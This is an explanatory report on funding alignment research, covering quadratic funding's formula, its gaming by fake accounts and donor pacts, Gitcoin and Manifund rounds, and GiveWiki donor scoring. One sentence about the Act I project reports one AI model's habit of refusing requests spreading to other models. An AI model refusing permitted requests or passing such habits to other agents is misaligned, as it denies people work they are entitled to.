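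Optimism's pause is also relevant to investors estimating whether a retroactive funder will pay. An alignment funder would have no token price to protect and no bank customers to win, but foundations change their priorities too. If Optimism's July 2021 promise had covered alignment research, a team that borrowed $100,000 for the five-year theory project would have finished its proof in the summer of 2026, when Optimism was forecasting a year without awards.

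## Why does quadratic funding favour many small donors, and how is it gamed?

In quadratic funding, people give their own money to projects, whereas Optimism's voters divided up tokens that belonged to someone else. The donations determine each project's share of a much larger matching pool. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed the mechanism in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones to choose.

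### The formula

If n donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a matching pool pays whatever the donations don't cover. One person who gives $100 attracts no match, because the square of √100 is 100. Two people who give $50 each bring the total to $200, so the pool adds $100. A hundred people who give $1 each bring it to $10,000, so the pool adds $9,900.

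The rule favours projects with many donors because it adds money for every pair of donors. Multiplying out the square gives a top-up of 2√(cᵢ × cⱼ) for each pair of donors i and j. The number of pairs rises from three with three donors to 4,950 with 100.

For the same reason, a project gains nothing by splitting in two if every donor divides their gift evenly between the halves. If the donors instead split into two equal groups, each funding one half, each half gets a quarter of the original total. Buterin and colleagues considered this a useful deterrent against many small groups duplicating each other's work.

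### Why it can fund public goods efficiently

Suppose that a total of F dollars for a project is worth Vᵢ(F) to donor i, and that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best amount of funding is the one at which another dollar would increase everyone's combined benefit by $1.

Ordinary donations stop well short of that because of free-riding. Each person gives only until another dollar would bring them less than $1 of benefit.

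Under the quadratic rule, a small extra gift from donor i raises the total at a rate of (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) ÷ √cᵢ dollars for each dollar given. The donor therefore stops when

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ ÷ (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)

where Vᵢ′(F) is donor i's benefit from the last dollar of funding. The right-hand side is the donor's share of the sum of square roots. Those shares add up to 1, so the benefits to all donors from the last dollar also add up to $1, which is the efficient level.

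For example, suppose 100 research groups use a tool, and each gains 2√F dollars when the tool receives F dollars. The best funding level is $10,000, which is worth $200 to each group and $20,000 to all of them. With ordinary donations, funding would stop at $1. Under the quadratic rule, each group gives $1 and the tool receives $10,000.

Almost all of that money comes from the pool. Freitas, in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (2023), therefore describes the mechanism as a way to learn people's preferences that is useful only to someone who already has the money. This requirement is less of a drawback in alignment research, where large funders have a greater shortage of people to judge grants than of money.

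The proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, act independently, give under a single identity and know how much the others value the project. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, dropped the last assumption and found that the rule is then efficient only in special cases. The example of the 100 groups is one of them, because each group's best gift is $1 whatever the others do. In most cases a donor has to guess what others will give. If 1,000 people each give $1 and one of them raises their gift to $2, the total rises by about $829. Freitas doubted that many donors would work that out.

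Many research projects also have a fixed budget. The tool project from the earlier examples costs $50,000 and may be worth nothing with $20,000, so its value doesn't rise smoothly with funding, as the formula assumes it does. Buterin and colleagues suggested letting donors withdraw their money until a project reaches its target.

### When the pool is too small

The top-ups the formula calls for grow roughly with the square of the number of donors. Pasquini (2020) concluded in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that nearly any real pool will run out. Organisers can then pay the same fraction, usually written α, of every top-up.

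Donors respond by giving less. According to Buterin and colleagues, funding stops when another dollar would produce about 1/α dollars of benefit. If the pool pays a tenth of the top-up in the 100-group example, each group gives about 11 cents and the tool gets about $119, far more than the $1 it would get from ordinary donations. But another dollar would still produce about $9 of benefit.

Buterin and colleagues argued that this shortfall is about the same for every project, so the money in a small pool is still divided sensibly. But Pasquini found that projects whose donors give similar amounts fall further short than projects that rely on one large donor, and that the gap widens as the pool shrinks. In *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), Pasquini proposed a variant in which projects receive money only from the pool and the organisers keep the donations for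 later rounds. This variant tends towards the best division of a limited pool, but only if everyone has perfect information.

### Does the theorem fit alignment research?

Suppose the tool project and the theory project enter a round with a $50,000 matching pool. A hundred people who would use the tool give that project $10 each, and three experts in the theory of debate give the theory project $1,000 each.

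| Project | Donations | Formula total | Top-up due | Paid from the pool | Donations plus pool money | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | $1,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $47,100 | $48,100 | $50,000 |
| Theory | $3,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 | $2,900 | $5,900 | $100,000 |

The theory project gets less than 6% of the pool, although its donors gave three times as much money as the tool project's and it has nearly twice the expected value per dollar. To match the tool project's formula total, it would need ten experts giving $1,000 each, or its three donors giving about $11,100 each.

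The theorem gives no reason to think this division is right, because it assumes that each donation measures the donor's own benefit. That assumption fits the tool project, whose donors can tell how much time it would save them. But if the theory project succeeds, most of the people who benefit will never have heard of it. The three experts' gifts reflect their judgment of whether the proof will work and matter, which hardly anyone else can assess. A hundred donors who can't judge the proof would increase the top-up without improving that judgment.

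Freitas raised the same objection to using quadratic funding for expert grantmaking. If several experts independently support a project, a funder has good reason to give it more, but not to multiply the money by the number of experts. Freitas thought voting suited the task better. One reader of *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* suggested giving each expert a budget to keep or donate. That would discourage careless donations, but a selfish expert would keep the money, and an unselfish expert's donation would still express an opinion about the project.

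Unselfish donors create another problem. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula pays too much when donors care about each other's benefit, because it counts some of that benefit more than once. If each of the 100 groups cared even 1% as much about every other group's benefit as about its own, each would give $3.96 and the tool would get about $39,600, nearly four times the efficient amount. The net gain would fall from $10,000 to about $200.

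When the pool is limited, any extra money one project receives comes from the others. Miller and colleagues imagined two projects, one that helps two people and one that helps a single person with many sympathisers. As the number of sympathisers grows, the second project's share approaches the whole pool. The theorem assumes that donors are selfish, but most people who donate to alignment research hope to help others.

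The rule gives some protection against harmful projects, because a lone optimist attracts no top-up. But 100 optimists attract a large one, and people who expect harm can't subtract anything. Buterin and colleagues considered letting these people pay to reduce a project's funding. If the risky project had the same donations as the tool project, ten critics paying $1,000 each would bring its total to zero. Critics could do the same to a good project, though, and Buterin and colleagues thought that whether to allow it would depend on the setting.

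### Fake accounts

Anyone who can pose as several people can collect the top-up meant for a group. If one person splits $100 evenly across 100 accounts, the formula gives a total of $10,000. In general, splitting a gift evenly across n accounts multiplies the total by n, compared with giving it from one account.

If an attacker enters a worthless project in the $50,000 round and gives it $100 in this way, the project gets about $4,300 from the pool, and the theory project's share falls to about $2,600. The attacker also gets the $100 back, because they own the worthless project.

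Buterin and colleagues estimated that such a fraud needs more than 1/α accounts to make a profit, or more than ten if the pool pays a tenth of each top-up. They left out the donations that the attacker gets back. With those included, two accounts are enough, since two gifts of $100 return $220 at that rate.

Quadratic voting on cryptocurrency networks gives a holder of w tokens √w votes. This is meant to limit the power of the rich, but one person can get more votes by splitting tokens across many digital wallets. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) replayed 50 past votes from five organisations and calculated how much money an attacker would need to match all the votes cast. With tokens split across wallets, the average cost was 1,172 to 4,039 times lower than under ordinary token voting, depending on the organisation. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange,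 it fell from about $300 million to $75,000. With the same $75,000 in one wallet, the attacker would have had under 0.4% of the votes needed.

Those factors don't apply to quadratic funding, where an attacker can win no more than the pool. They also depend on other voters not turning out to stop the attack. The analysis of fees is more useful for funding rounds. Charging for each wallet, or requiring a minimum balance, makes the attack more expensive, but an attacker who doubles their budget can still open twice as many wallets and cast twice as many votes. An honest holder with twice the tokens gets only 41% more votes. Fees that rise with each additional wallet could work, but the organisers would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

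### Pacts between donors

Real people can achieve the same effect by cooperating. Suppose two project owners each have $1,000 to donate. If each gives it all to their own project, each project gets $1,000. If each gives $500 to both projects, each project gets $2,000. Ben and Chloe made the same trade with their votes on retroactive awards, where Yu and colleagues found a gain of √2. The gain here is a factor of two because quadratic funding squares the sum of the square roots of the donations.

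Each owner would do better still by cheating. If one keeps the bargain and the other gives everything to their own project, the cheat's project gets about $2,914 and the other's project gets $500. Pasquini pointed out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain from cooperating but each gains more by betraying the other.

Buterin and colleagues hoped that the same temptation would break up larger groups. In their example, a cartel of 100 people each give $1,000 to one project, and the pool pays a tenth of the formula total. The project collects $1 million, and each member gets $10,000 back. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, ending up $801 better off than by contributing.

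Pasquini was less reassured, because members who keep a pact can profit even when many others cheat. Suppose 25 project owners agree to split their donations evenly among all 25 projects. If the pool pays every top-up in full, those who keep the pact profit as long as more than five of the 25 keep it. If the pool pays only a twentieth of each top-up, about 15 must keep it.

Members of a pact still gain by cheating in a single round, but people who expect to meet again can punish cheats by refusing to deal with them next time. Pasquini proved that this can sustain pacts when rounds continue indefinitely. Projects in different categories make especially good pact partners if each category has its own pool, because they don't compete for the same money. Alignment is a small field where the same people would apply every year, so pacts could last. Outsiders would also struggle to tell pacts from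 honest admiration, since good researchers often support each other's work.

### Defences and their costs

Buterin and colleagues wrote that quadratic funding can't work without effective identity checks. They also wanted organisers to audit small groups that collect a lot of money, and to set penalties much larger than the fraud, since it may go undetected.

Identity checks deter an attacker only if passing them costs more than the attack earns. In the example round, 100 fake accounts earned about $4,300, so each identity would have to cost more than about $43. Bennett and colleagues list three problems with existing systems. Some require people to give up private data such as face or eye scans, some exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and attackers can buy credentials from people who have passed the checks. Checks also can't detect a project owner who gives 100 real friends $1 each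 and asks them to donate it to the project.

They also do nothing to stop two rich partners. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin showed that two people who trust each other can draw an unlimited top-up by putting large sums into a fake project and sharing the proceeds. In the example round, two partners who each put $100,000 into a fake project would get their $200,000 back and collect about $32,800 from the pool.

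The top-up is a sum over pairs of donors, and Buterin's remedy, the pairwise discount, reduces each pair's contribution to it according to how much the two give to the same projects. Two partners who back only each other's projects soon attract very little top-up, while two strangers who support one project in common lose hardly any. But a reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies* gave the example of people who support every climate project because they care about climate change. Over time their donations would attract almost no top-up, even though they had never coordinated. Three experts who independently chose to fund the same ten good alignment projects would be penalised in the same way.

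*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) proposed rewarding agreement between groups instead of between individuals. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that mainly supports open-source software, adopted a version called connection-oriented cluster matching. Each project's donors form a group, and a donor's weight in the group is the share of their total giving that went to that project.

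To calculate a project's top-up, the formula compares every pair of groups. For groups A and B, it multiplies each donation to the project from someone in A but not B by that donor's weight in A, then adds up the results. It does the same for donors in B but not A, using their weights in B. It then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The top-up is twice the sum of these square roots across all pairs.

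A hundred fake accounts that give only to the attacker's project all belong to one group, so the project gets no top-up. But the tool project also gets no top-up if its 100 honest donors give to nothing else.

Suppose instead that half of the tool project's donors each give another $10 to a second project and the other half each give another $10 to a third, while each of the three experts gives another $1,000 to a different project. The tool project's top-up falls from $99,000 to $500 because its donors now count as two groups. The theory project's top-up falls from $6,000 to $3,000, so it would receive about $42,900 of the $50,000 pool. If the three experts had all chosen the same second project, the theory project would have received nothing. The award depends heavily on where donors made their other donations, which is weak evidence of whether the theorem will matter.

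Attackers can exploit this too. If the 100 fake accounts also spread $100 evenly across ten other projects, the attacker's top-up rises from nothing to $450, almost as much as the tool project's. Miller and colleagues didn't design the formula mainly to stop fraud, and Gitcoin uses other methods for that.

An earlier version had a stronger guarantee that if a group's members all gave more, the top-up would grow only with the square root of the increase. But Gitcoin's donors had so many projects in common that the formula reduced nearly every donation, and the awards were almost equal. Staff and organisers worried that the formula no longer favoured good projects, so Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee.

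They then simulated 25 donors in five groups, all supporting one project. The new formula came at least as close to the best funding level as the original one, whether or not donors cared about each other and even when the groups poorly reflected who cared about whom. But the simulation had an unlimited pool and donors who gave the amount that suited them best, so it didn't test how well the formula chooses between research projects. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the research.

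Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had organised rounds, and all of them thought the new formula distributed money better than the original rule. But half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a top-up. One objected that it penalised donors who had independently reached the same conclusion about which projects were doing good work.

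Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) recommends quadratic funding for large, diverse communities and warns against using it in tight-knit groups. It also says that new projects and projects with few supporters may struggle. A round for alignment research would have all of these problems, since the few people able to judge a theorem about debate are likely to know each other and support the same projects.

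## What have quadratic funding rounds shown?

Gitcoin, whose rounds began in 2019, has the longest record with quadratic funding. By April 2025 it had distributed more than $60 million, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025). Most recipients build free software for Ethereum or teach people to use it. The rounds are therefore good evidence of how donors and cheats respond to the formula, but weaker evidence of whether donors can judge research.

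### Who received the money

The rounds peaked in December 2021, when the twelfth raised $6.1 million, roughly three times as much as the one before, for about 1,800 projects. These figures come from *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model wrote from Gitcoin's forum archive. In August 2024, 11 community-run rounds together gave $933,000 to 517 projects, and 7,700 donors took part.

Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) compares the round's results with the grants of the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network. The foundation paid overwhelmingly for technology, while Gitcoin's donors ranked the educational site EthHub second and put two similar projects in the top 20. Buterin concluded that the foundation had undervalued such work. But he helped invent the mechanism, and donors may have favored educational sites because many people visit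 them and remember their names, while few know who maintains the code underneath their software.

Popular projects could also take a large share of the funding. In the eleventh round, one project took about 65% of its category's money, and in the next round Gitcoin capped each project's match at 2.5%. A cap limits how much one project can take, but once a project reaches it, further donors don't increase its match, so the formula loses some of the information it is supposed to use. In a 2025 round with a $200,000 pool, ten of the 55 projects reached the $10,000 cap and received half the pool in equal shares.

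### The fake accounts of Round 14

In June 2022, 44,886 accounts donated in Gitcoin's fourteenth round, and its fraud team excluded 16,073 of them from the matching calculation. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that the exclusions protected $879,000, or 25.4%, of the matching money.

Many of these accounts belonged to people with little interest in the matching pool. They donated from several accounts in the hope of collecting several shares of an airdrop, the free tokens that cryptocurrency projects sometimes give to early supporters. Their donations still pulled matching money towards the projects they chose. Gitcoin also found project owners running large numbers of accounts, and people paying influencers to announce that a project was likely to reward its donors. Alignment researchers rarely have tokens to give away, so a round for their work would probably attract far fewer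 fake accounts, although a dishonest project owner would have the same reason to create them.

Gitcoin flagged accounts in three ways. Reviewers examined random samples and marked 641 accounts as fake. Rules for detecting suspicious patterns, such as a long run of donations to the same project, flagged 6,074. A machine-learning model trained on the reviewers' decisions and the rules flagged the other 9,358.

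Gitcoin used the reviewers' samples to estimate how many accounts were fake in all, which makes it possible to check the flags.

| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Accounts flagged | Share flagged | Flags per 100 estimated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 5.3% | 83 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 27.9% | 170 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | about 12% | 84 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 35.8% | 162 |

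In Round 14, the estimate of 22.1% corresponds to about 9,900 fake accounts. Even if the filters had caught all of them, about 6,200 of the flagged accounts, or 38%, would have belonged to real, separate people. Those people would make up nearly 18% of all honest donors. At the top of Gitcoin's margin of error, 30% of the flags would still be wrong. Part of the $879,000 therefore probably moved away from projects that real people had chosen to support. The reviewers could be wrong too, since they were judging strangers from their account activity.

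Gitcoin blamed the excess partly on a cut in human reviewing, which left the model relying too heavily on the rules. It paid $17,050 for 12,000 reviews in Round 13 but only $3,000 for 3,000 in Round 14. The cut saved $10,000 to $15,000 for the season, while the flags redirected $879,000 in Round 14. Gitcoin still thought the errors probably hadn't changed the outcome materially.

Stricter identity checks would also have excluded honest people. Gitcoin gave the example of 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If only 20 people complete every check and another 20 complete some, the other 60 accounts have no influence. If everyone can take part and a filter then removes 15 accounts, two of them by mistake, 85 remain, including seven fakes. Gitcoin thought the second result was closer to the aim of giving many people a say.

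Filters also have trouble distinguishing genuine communities from colluding donors. Lessa Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett (2022), in *Colluding Communities or New Markets?*, used an algorithm to split the donors and projects of Gitcoin's Round 8 into five groups, then looked closely at three. In one, many donors supported a single project and had few links to the rest of Gitcoin, as they would in a fake-account attack. But some of these donors may have belonged to well-supported communities that were new to Gitcoin, including one in China. The researchers recommended that people, not an algorithm alone, decide such cases. They had chosen the other two groups because they knew the communities first-hand, so their idea of a healthy pattern came partly from people like themselves. A filter in an alignment round could likewise flag genuine donors to a laboratory in a country where the field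 is new.

### Money problems and mechanism problems

In April 2025 Gitcoin announced that it would close Grants Lab, the unit that built Grants Stack, its software for running funding rounds. It explained that Gitcoin as a whole was earning about $1 million a year and spending about $3 million, and that a weak cryptocurrency market made it hard to earn more. Its interim director wrote that demand for Grants Lab had never been higher and that the unit was having to turn away potential partners.

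The closure is therefore poor evidence against quadratic funding. Grants Lab had already used nine funding mechanisms in the previous year, and Gitcoin kept its own grants programme running, with money to last until "2029ish". The closure does show that organisations liked the software but weren't willing to pay enough for it, a common problem for tools that serve the public good.

Gitcoin had separate reasons for relying less on quadratic funding. In its spring 2025 round, it kept the formula for early-stage projects but paid 30 established builders retroactively, based on measurements of their work. One community added AI models to a quadratic round and had them assess 50 projects competing for $96,000.

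The autumn 2025 round distributed about $1.8 million through six mechanisms. These included retroactive funding and conviction voting, in which support for a project counts for more the longer a voter leaves it in place. Organisers used secret ballots for privacy projects so that nobody could check whether a bribed voter had voted as agreed. In the largest category, developer tools, organisers put $350,000 into a method that combined prediction markets with about 500 assessments by 50 evaluators. They put $200,000 into quadratic matching.

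The quadratic matching pool was $300,000, about a sixth of the round's funding. The 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 78 projects, so they directed about eight dollars from the pool for each dollar they gave. Donors had given $95,278 in the spring, when 235 projects took part. Donations per project rose from about $405 to $470, so the drop in total donations doesn't show that donors were losing interest.

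A more serious concern is that donors' choices concentrated matching money on analytics and other visible tools in the category for software that connects different networks. Gitcoin reported that reviews after the round found quadratic funding alone "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Similarly, in Optimism's retroactive rounds, reports earned more than the data systems behind them. Much alignment research is even less visible than such infrastructure.

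Gitcoin also presented the autumn round as a success in raising outside money. It gave the partners' share as 54%, but it calculated this by dividing the partners' $632,500 by its own $1,175,000. The partners supplied 35% of the total. Gitcoin would have to double that share to meet its target of about 70% outside money in its next round, planned for the second quarter of 2026.

*Gitcoin 2026 Strategy* put the organisation's reserves at about $20 million, enough for four to seven years. The planned round would focus on a single subject, probably d/acc, Buterin's term for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Gitcoin hoped to raise outside money, find at least two very promising projects and satisfy participants. The strategy described a year of short experiments and ruled out a return to expensive grant cycles.

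### A round for the effective altruism community

The quadratic round closest to alignment funding was EA Community Choice, which Manifund ran in August 2024 for projects that had helped people in the effective altruism movement. An anonymous donor supplied $200,000, half for participants to give away and half for the matching pool.

Anyone could claim $100. Participants could claim up to $700 more for things like organising a local group, working full-time in the movement or pledging a tenth of their income to charity. They could add their own money, which also counted towards the match. Under the formula, someone who put $800 into one project had about 2.8 times as much influence as someone who put in $100.

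According to *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, Manifund divided the pool in proportion to each project's formula total, so even a project with one donor could get something. Participants could support their own projects if they disclosed it. Manifund suggested that they judge projects by how much value they had personally received, which is close to what the theorem assumes. But participants couldn't keep the money, so they were in effect voting, and a gift of $100 didn't show that a project was worth $100 to them.

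The round's page on Manifund lists 79 projects and 340 participants. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account shows 54 matching payments totaling $99,230. The median payment was about $480, and four projects received 64% of the money.

| Main subject | Projects paid | Matching money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 14 | $38,800 | 39% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1 | $24,600 | 25% |
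| AI safety | 11 | $18,900 | 19% |
| Other | 28 | $16,800 | 17% |

Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue, which many participants would have used. One project, Act I, received $14,830 of the money for AI safety. The other ten shared about $4,100, including $1,501 for MATS, which trains alignment researchers, and $575 for an interpretability fellowship. Larger funders already supported some of these projects, so donors may have reasonably thought their gifts would matter more elsewhere.

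Act I is the project on the list closest to alignment research. People and several AI models talk in a shared chat room, and the organiser watches how the models affect one another, for example when one model's habit of refusing requests spreads to others. Austin Chen, who ran the round for Manifund, first removed the project because it looked like a research study rather than a community project. He readmitted it after the organiser argued that it also drew people into AI safety. Most alignment research would have had more trouble qualifying as a community project, so the field's small share of the money is weak evidence of how it would do in a round of its own.

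Supporters' comments on *Act I*'s Manifund page suggest that much of the project's success came from an online following. Some supporters were participants who said they had learned a lot from it. Others mainly enjoyed the posts about it, and one called it "too good of a content generator to not donate to". A less entertaining project could be just as useful for alignment but attract far fewer donors.

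### Supporters, friends and coordination

The third-largest match, $14,216, went to a website that helps people find events and groups opposing factory farming. Manifund's *Connect For Animals* page has many short messages of praise, some from the project's volunteers, its developer and a partner organisation. The developer disclosed his connection in a second comment. According to Manifund, the project raised a total of $21,100, so at most about $6,900 came from donors. The pool added at least two dollars for each dollar donated. The average for the round was at most one dollar if participants spent all of the $100,000 Manifund gave them.

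None of this is evidence of cheating, since any well-run charity asks its supporters for help. But Lessa Bernardineli and colleagues pointed out that, because the pool is fixed, almost any community that mobilises its members would be colluding as the mechanism's inventors define it. Manifund could not have banned such mobilising without also banning the broad support that the formula rewards.

Before the round, readers asked Chen what would stop someone from opening 100 accounts or recruiting strangers online. He was not very worried, because he trusted the community, the sums were small, Manifund would watch sign-ups and all donations would be public. He thought it was reasonable to ask followers on X to take part. He also mostly took people's word about the roles that earned them extra money, and reserved the right to change the results if anyone exploited the rules.

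Another of his reasons was that nobody could withdraw the money for themselves. But participants could donate to their own projects, and Act I's organiser was raising money partly for living expenses. Readers disagreed about vote trading. One warned that many people would see nothing wrong with swapping small donations, although it undermines quadratic funding, and asked Manifund to state its rules clearly. Another had assumed such swaps were basically fine.

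### How donors made their choices

The $100,000 ran out within hours, so the participants were mostly people who had been following closely. One couple had $600 between them because only one partner had claimed money in time. They spent three evenings reading all the proposals separately and then comparing notes, and gave 17 projects $10 to $100 each.

They spread the money partly because of the match, since a $10 gift adds about a third as much to a project's sum of square roots as a $100 gift, at a tenth of the cost. But they did it mainly because they thought one more sign of support was worth more to a project than another $10. Another donor, who was using other money held on Manifund, was surprised by how much the wish to encourage volunteers had influenced the choices. A funder who read these results as estimates of value would be misled, because some of the gifts were meant more as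 encouragement.

Spreading donations isn't always the best strategy, even for someone who values several projects equally. In an example from a reader of the announcement, three donors have $1 each and the pool holds $3. One donor supports only project B and another only project C. The third likes A and B equally and has no interest in C. If the third donor gives everything to B, the formula totals are 4 for B and 1 for C, so B receives 80% of the pool. If the donor splits the dollar between A and B, those two projects together receive about 77%. When the pool is fixed, a donor can do better by concentrating on a project that already has supporters, and because donations were public, participants could see which projects those were.

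The couple disliked donations to one's own project because the round then lost the information it was meant to collect. As far as they could tell, most participants gave nothing to their own projects, and the few who gave anything to them gave all their money.

They also found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than the AI ones, with clearer plans and more experienced teams. One partner, who was sceptical of the risks from AI, suggested that the best AI projects already had funding and had not needed to apply. This would be a problem for any small round in alignment research, whatever formula it used. Manifund had no panel of grantmakers divide the same pool, so the round can't show whether the participants chose better than experts would have. Manifund invited donors to fund a similar round for technical AI safety projects, in which most of the voters would presumably know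 the field.

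## Can donors' track records show others where to give?

In EA Community Choice, $100 from someone who had studied a project for days counted as much as $100 from a casual fan. Donor-reputation scoring would have given the first donor more influence if their earlier gifts had turned out well. Drescher's team made the main attempt to use this scoring in AI safety. After giving up tradable certificates, the team ran the site AI Safety Impact Markets, which it renamed the AI Safety GiveWiki later in 2023.

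According to *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, large foundations struggle to evaluate grants under about $100,000 cheaply enough to make them worthwhile. Venture capital firms have a similar problem and leave the first investment to founders' friends and individual investors. Drescher's team hoped that donors who knew a researcher or a technical field would make these smaller grants in AI safety, and that donors with money but little time would follow their choices.

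### How GiveWiki scored donors

Donors logged their gifts, including gifts from earlier years, and a charity could veto a false entry. When a project finished, evaluators rated it. They were supposed to ask how much they would pay to bring the result into existence, or to undo it if it did harm. The site then calculated

donor score = sum over rated projects of (donor's share of the credit × project's rating)

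GiveWiki described the donor's share only in words. According to *A fresh FAQ on impact markets*, the share is larger for bigger and earlier gifts. Timing counts only through the order of the gifts, so the first donor gains nothing extra if the second gives a year later.

Suppose, for illustration, that each donor's share is proportional to the size of their gift divided by its place in the order of giving. Dana, Eli and Fay have supported a dataset that evaluators rated at 200 and a course they rated at 100.

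| Donor | Gift to the dataset | Gift to the course | Donor score | Score if size is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $1,000, first | $3,000, first | 115 | 176 |
| Eli | $2,000, second | $2,000, second | 65 | 88 |
| Fay | $9,000, third | None | 120 | 36 |

In the dataset, the three gifts count as $1,000, $1,000 and $3,000, so Fay gets 60% of the credit, or 120 points. She ranks first overall, although she gave last and backed only one project. If only the order of the gifts counted, she would rank last. Drescher's team worried that one large early gift to an outstanding project could keep a donor at the top for years, so it tried a score that ignored size and another that counted only the past year's gifts.

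GiveWiki used donor scores to rank new projects by support. A donor's weight depended on their rank among donors, so the first of 92 donors counted only slightly more than the second. Drescher reasoned that wealth is probably spread much more unequally than expertise. In the example, Fay's weight is 3, Dana's is 2 and Eli's is 1. If Dana and then Eli each give $1,000 to the theory project, Eli's later gift counts as $500, and the project's support is 2 × $1,000 + 1 × $500 = 2,500. If Fay alone gives $1,000 to a podcast, its support would be 3,000, but GiveWiki ignored any donor who supplied more than 90% of a project's support, so the podcast scores zero.

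That rule stopped one rich donor from deciding the ranking. It also hid projects that only one good judge had noticed, the ones the site most needed to find.

### What GiveWiki recommended

By December 2023 the site held data on gifts from 220 donors to 88 projects. Most of the data came from public records, including grants by Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund, and a public database of donations. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records. The calculation gave 92 donors and 33 projects a score above zero.

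The top three projects were FAR AI, which researches the robustness and inner workings of AI models; the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international policy; and the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory. The scores hardly separated them from the rest, since 22 projects scored between 186 and 213.

The three highest-ranked donors were Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. GiveWiki acknowledged that its top recommendations mostly showed which projects were popular with grantmakers in effective altruism. Donors who followed those recommendations would largely have copied the big funders, whose blind spots the site was meant to correct.

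The scores were based on few evaluations. The first two rounds had only three evaluators. For the third, in November 2023, GiveWiki recruited ten outside evaluators, but some turned out not to have time. It first asked them to rate individual papers and events, but only ten of these received more than one evaluation and only two received more than two. GiveWiki dropped those ratings and relied on a second exercise, in which each evaluator divided 1,000 imaginary credits among projects according to their impact. The published averages cover 21 projects.

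The credits also could not be negative, so backing a harmful project did not count against donors in the rankings, although the original plan was to let evaluators mark such projects down.

AI Safety Events, which runs social events at research conferences, received the second-most credits but was not recommended because too few of its donors had logged gifts. The Alignment Research Center was not among the 21 projects, but it reached the top three because its donors had done well elsewhere. The system was meant to work this way, but it makes the recommendation only as good as the evidence that those donors can choose well.

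It is unclear whether GiveWiki moved much money. In autumn 2023, the total that interested donors said they might direct with its help rose from $391,000 (38 people) to more than $700,000 (over 50 people). These were approximate yearly budgets entered on a short form, and none of the donors had promised to follow the rankings. When the total was $614,401, GiveWiki told people who logged their gifts that they might influence some fraction of it, probably under 10%, which would be at most about $61,000. It asked donors to record the gifts they made on its advice, but there is no public total of those gifts.

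The site also seems to have stopped running. Drescher posted nothing about it on the Effective Altruism Forum after 7 December 2023, and by mid-2026 was looking for grantmaking jobs and listed the evaluator among earlier projects. The site ran only briefly, and nobody compared the later results of the projects it recommended with those of similar projects it ranked lower. It is therefore still unclear whether donors' track records can show others where to give.

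### How sensible people end up copying each other

GiveWiki encouraged donors to follow one another. It told applicants that a gift from a top donor would move their project up the list, where more donors would see it, and that success could snowball. Following others helps if each new donor adds some knowledge, but if later donors only copy earlier ones, their gifts may add no information.

Two papers from 1992 explain how this can happen among people who reason correctly. In Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, people choose one after another from many options. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, uses a simpler choice between two.

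Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Each donor looks into it and gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The donors decide in turn, and each can see what earlier donors did but not why. A donor who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own hint.

The first donor follows their hint. So does the second, because even if the two hints conflict they only cancel out. If both donors give, the third donor knows that two hints were good. Suppose the third donor's own hint is bad. The chance that the proposal is good is still

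(0.7² × 0.3) ÷ (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

So the third donor gives too, whatever their own hint. The fourth donor can work out that the third gift reveals nothing about the third donor's hint, so they are in the same position. Everyone after that also gives, and their private hints never come out. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two donors refuse, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way.

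If the first two disagree, the third donor starts afresh. The cascade that eventually forms is right with probability

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

In the other 16% of cases, donors either keep funding a bad project or keep rejecting a good one. If 100 donors had instead written down their hints and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong in fewer than one in 50,000 cases.

A visible track record can make this worse. Suppose the first donor has the highest score and really is the best, with hints that are right 75% of the time. If the second donor's hint disagrees, there is still a 56% chance that the first donor is right, so the second donor copies the first. Everybody else does the same, and the group is right 75% of the time. If nobody had known who the best donor was, the second donor's hint would have counted too, and the group would have been right about 86% of the time. Knowing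 who the expert is improves the group's decisions only if that expert is right more than about 93% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and his colleagues stressed, because they rest on little evidence. A single published review can reverse a cascade if donors trust it more than the first two gifts. The model also leaves out a problem with donation sites, which show who gave but not who read the proposal and decided against it.

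### Evidence from songs, loans and crowdfunding

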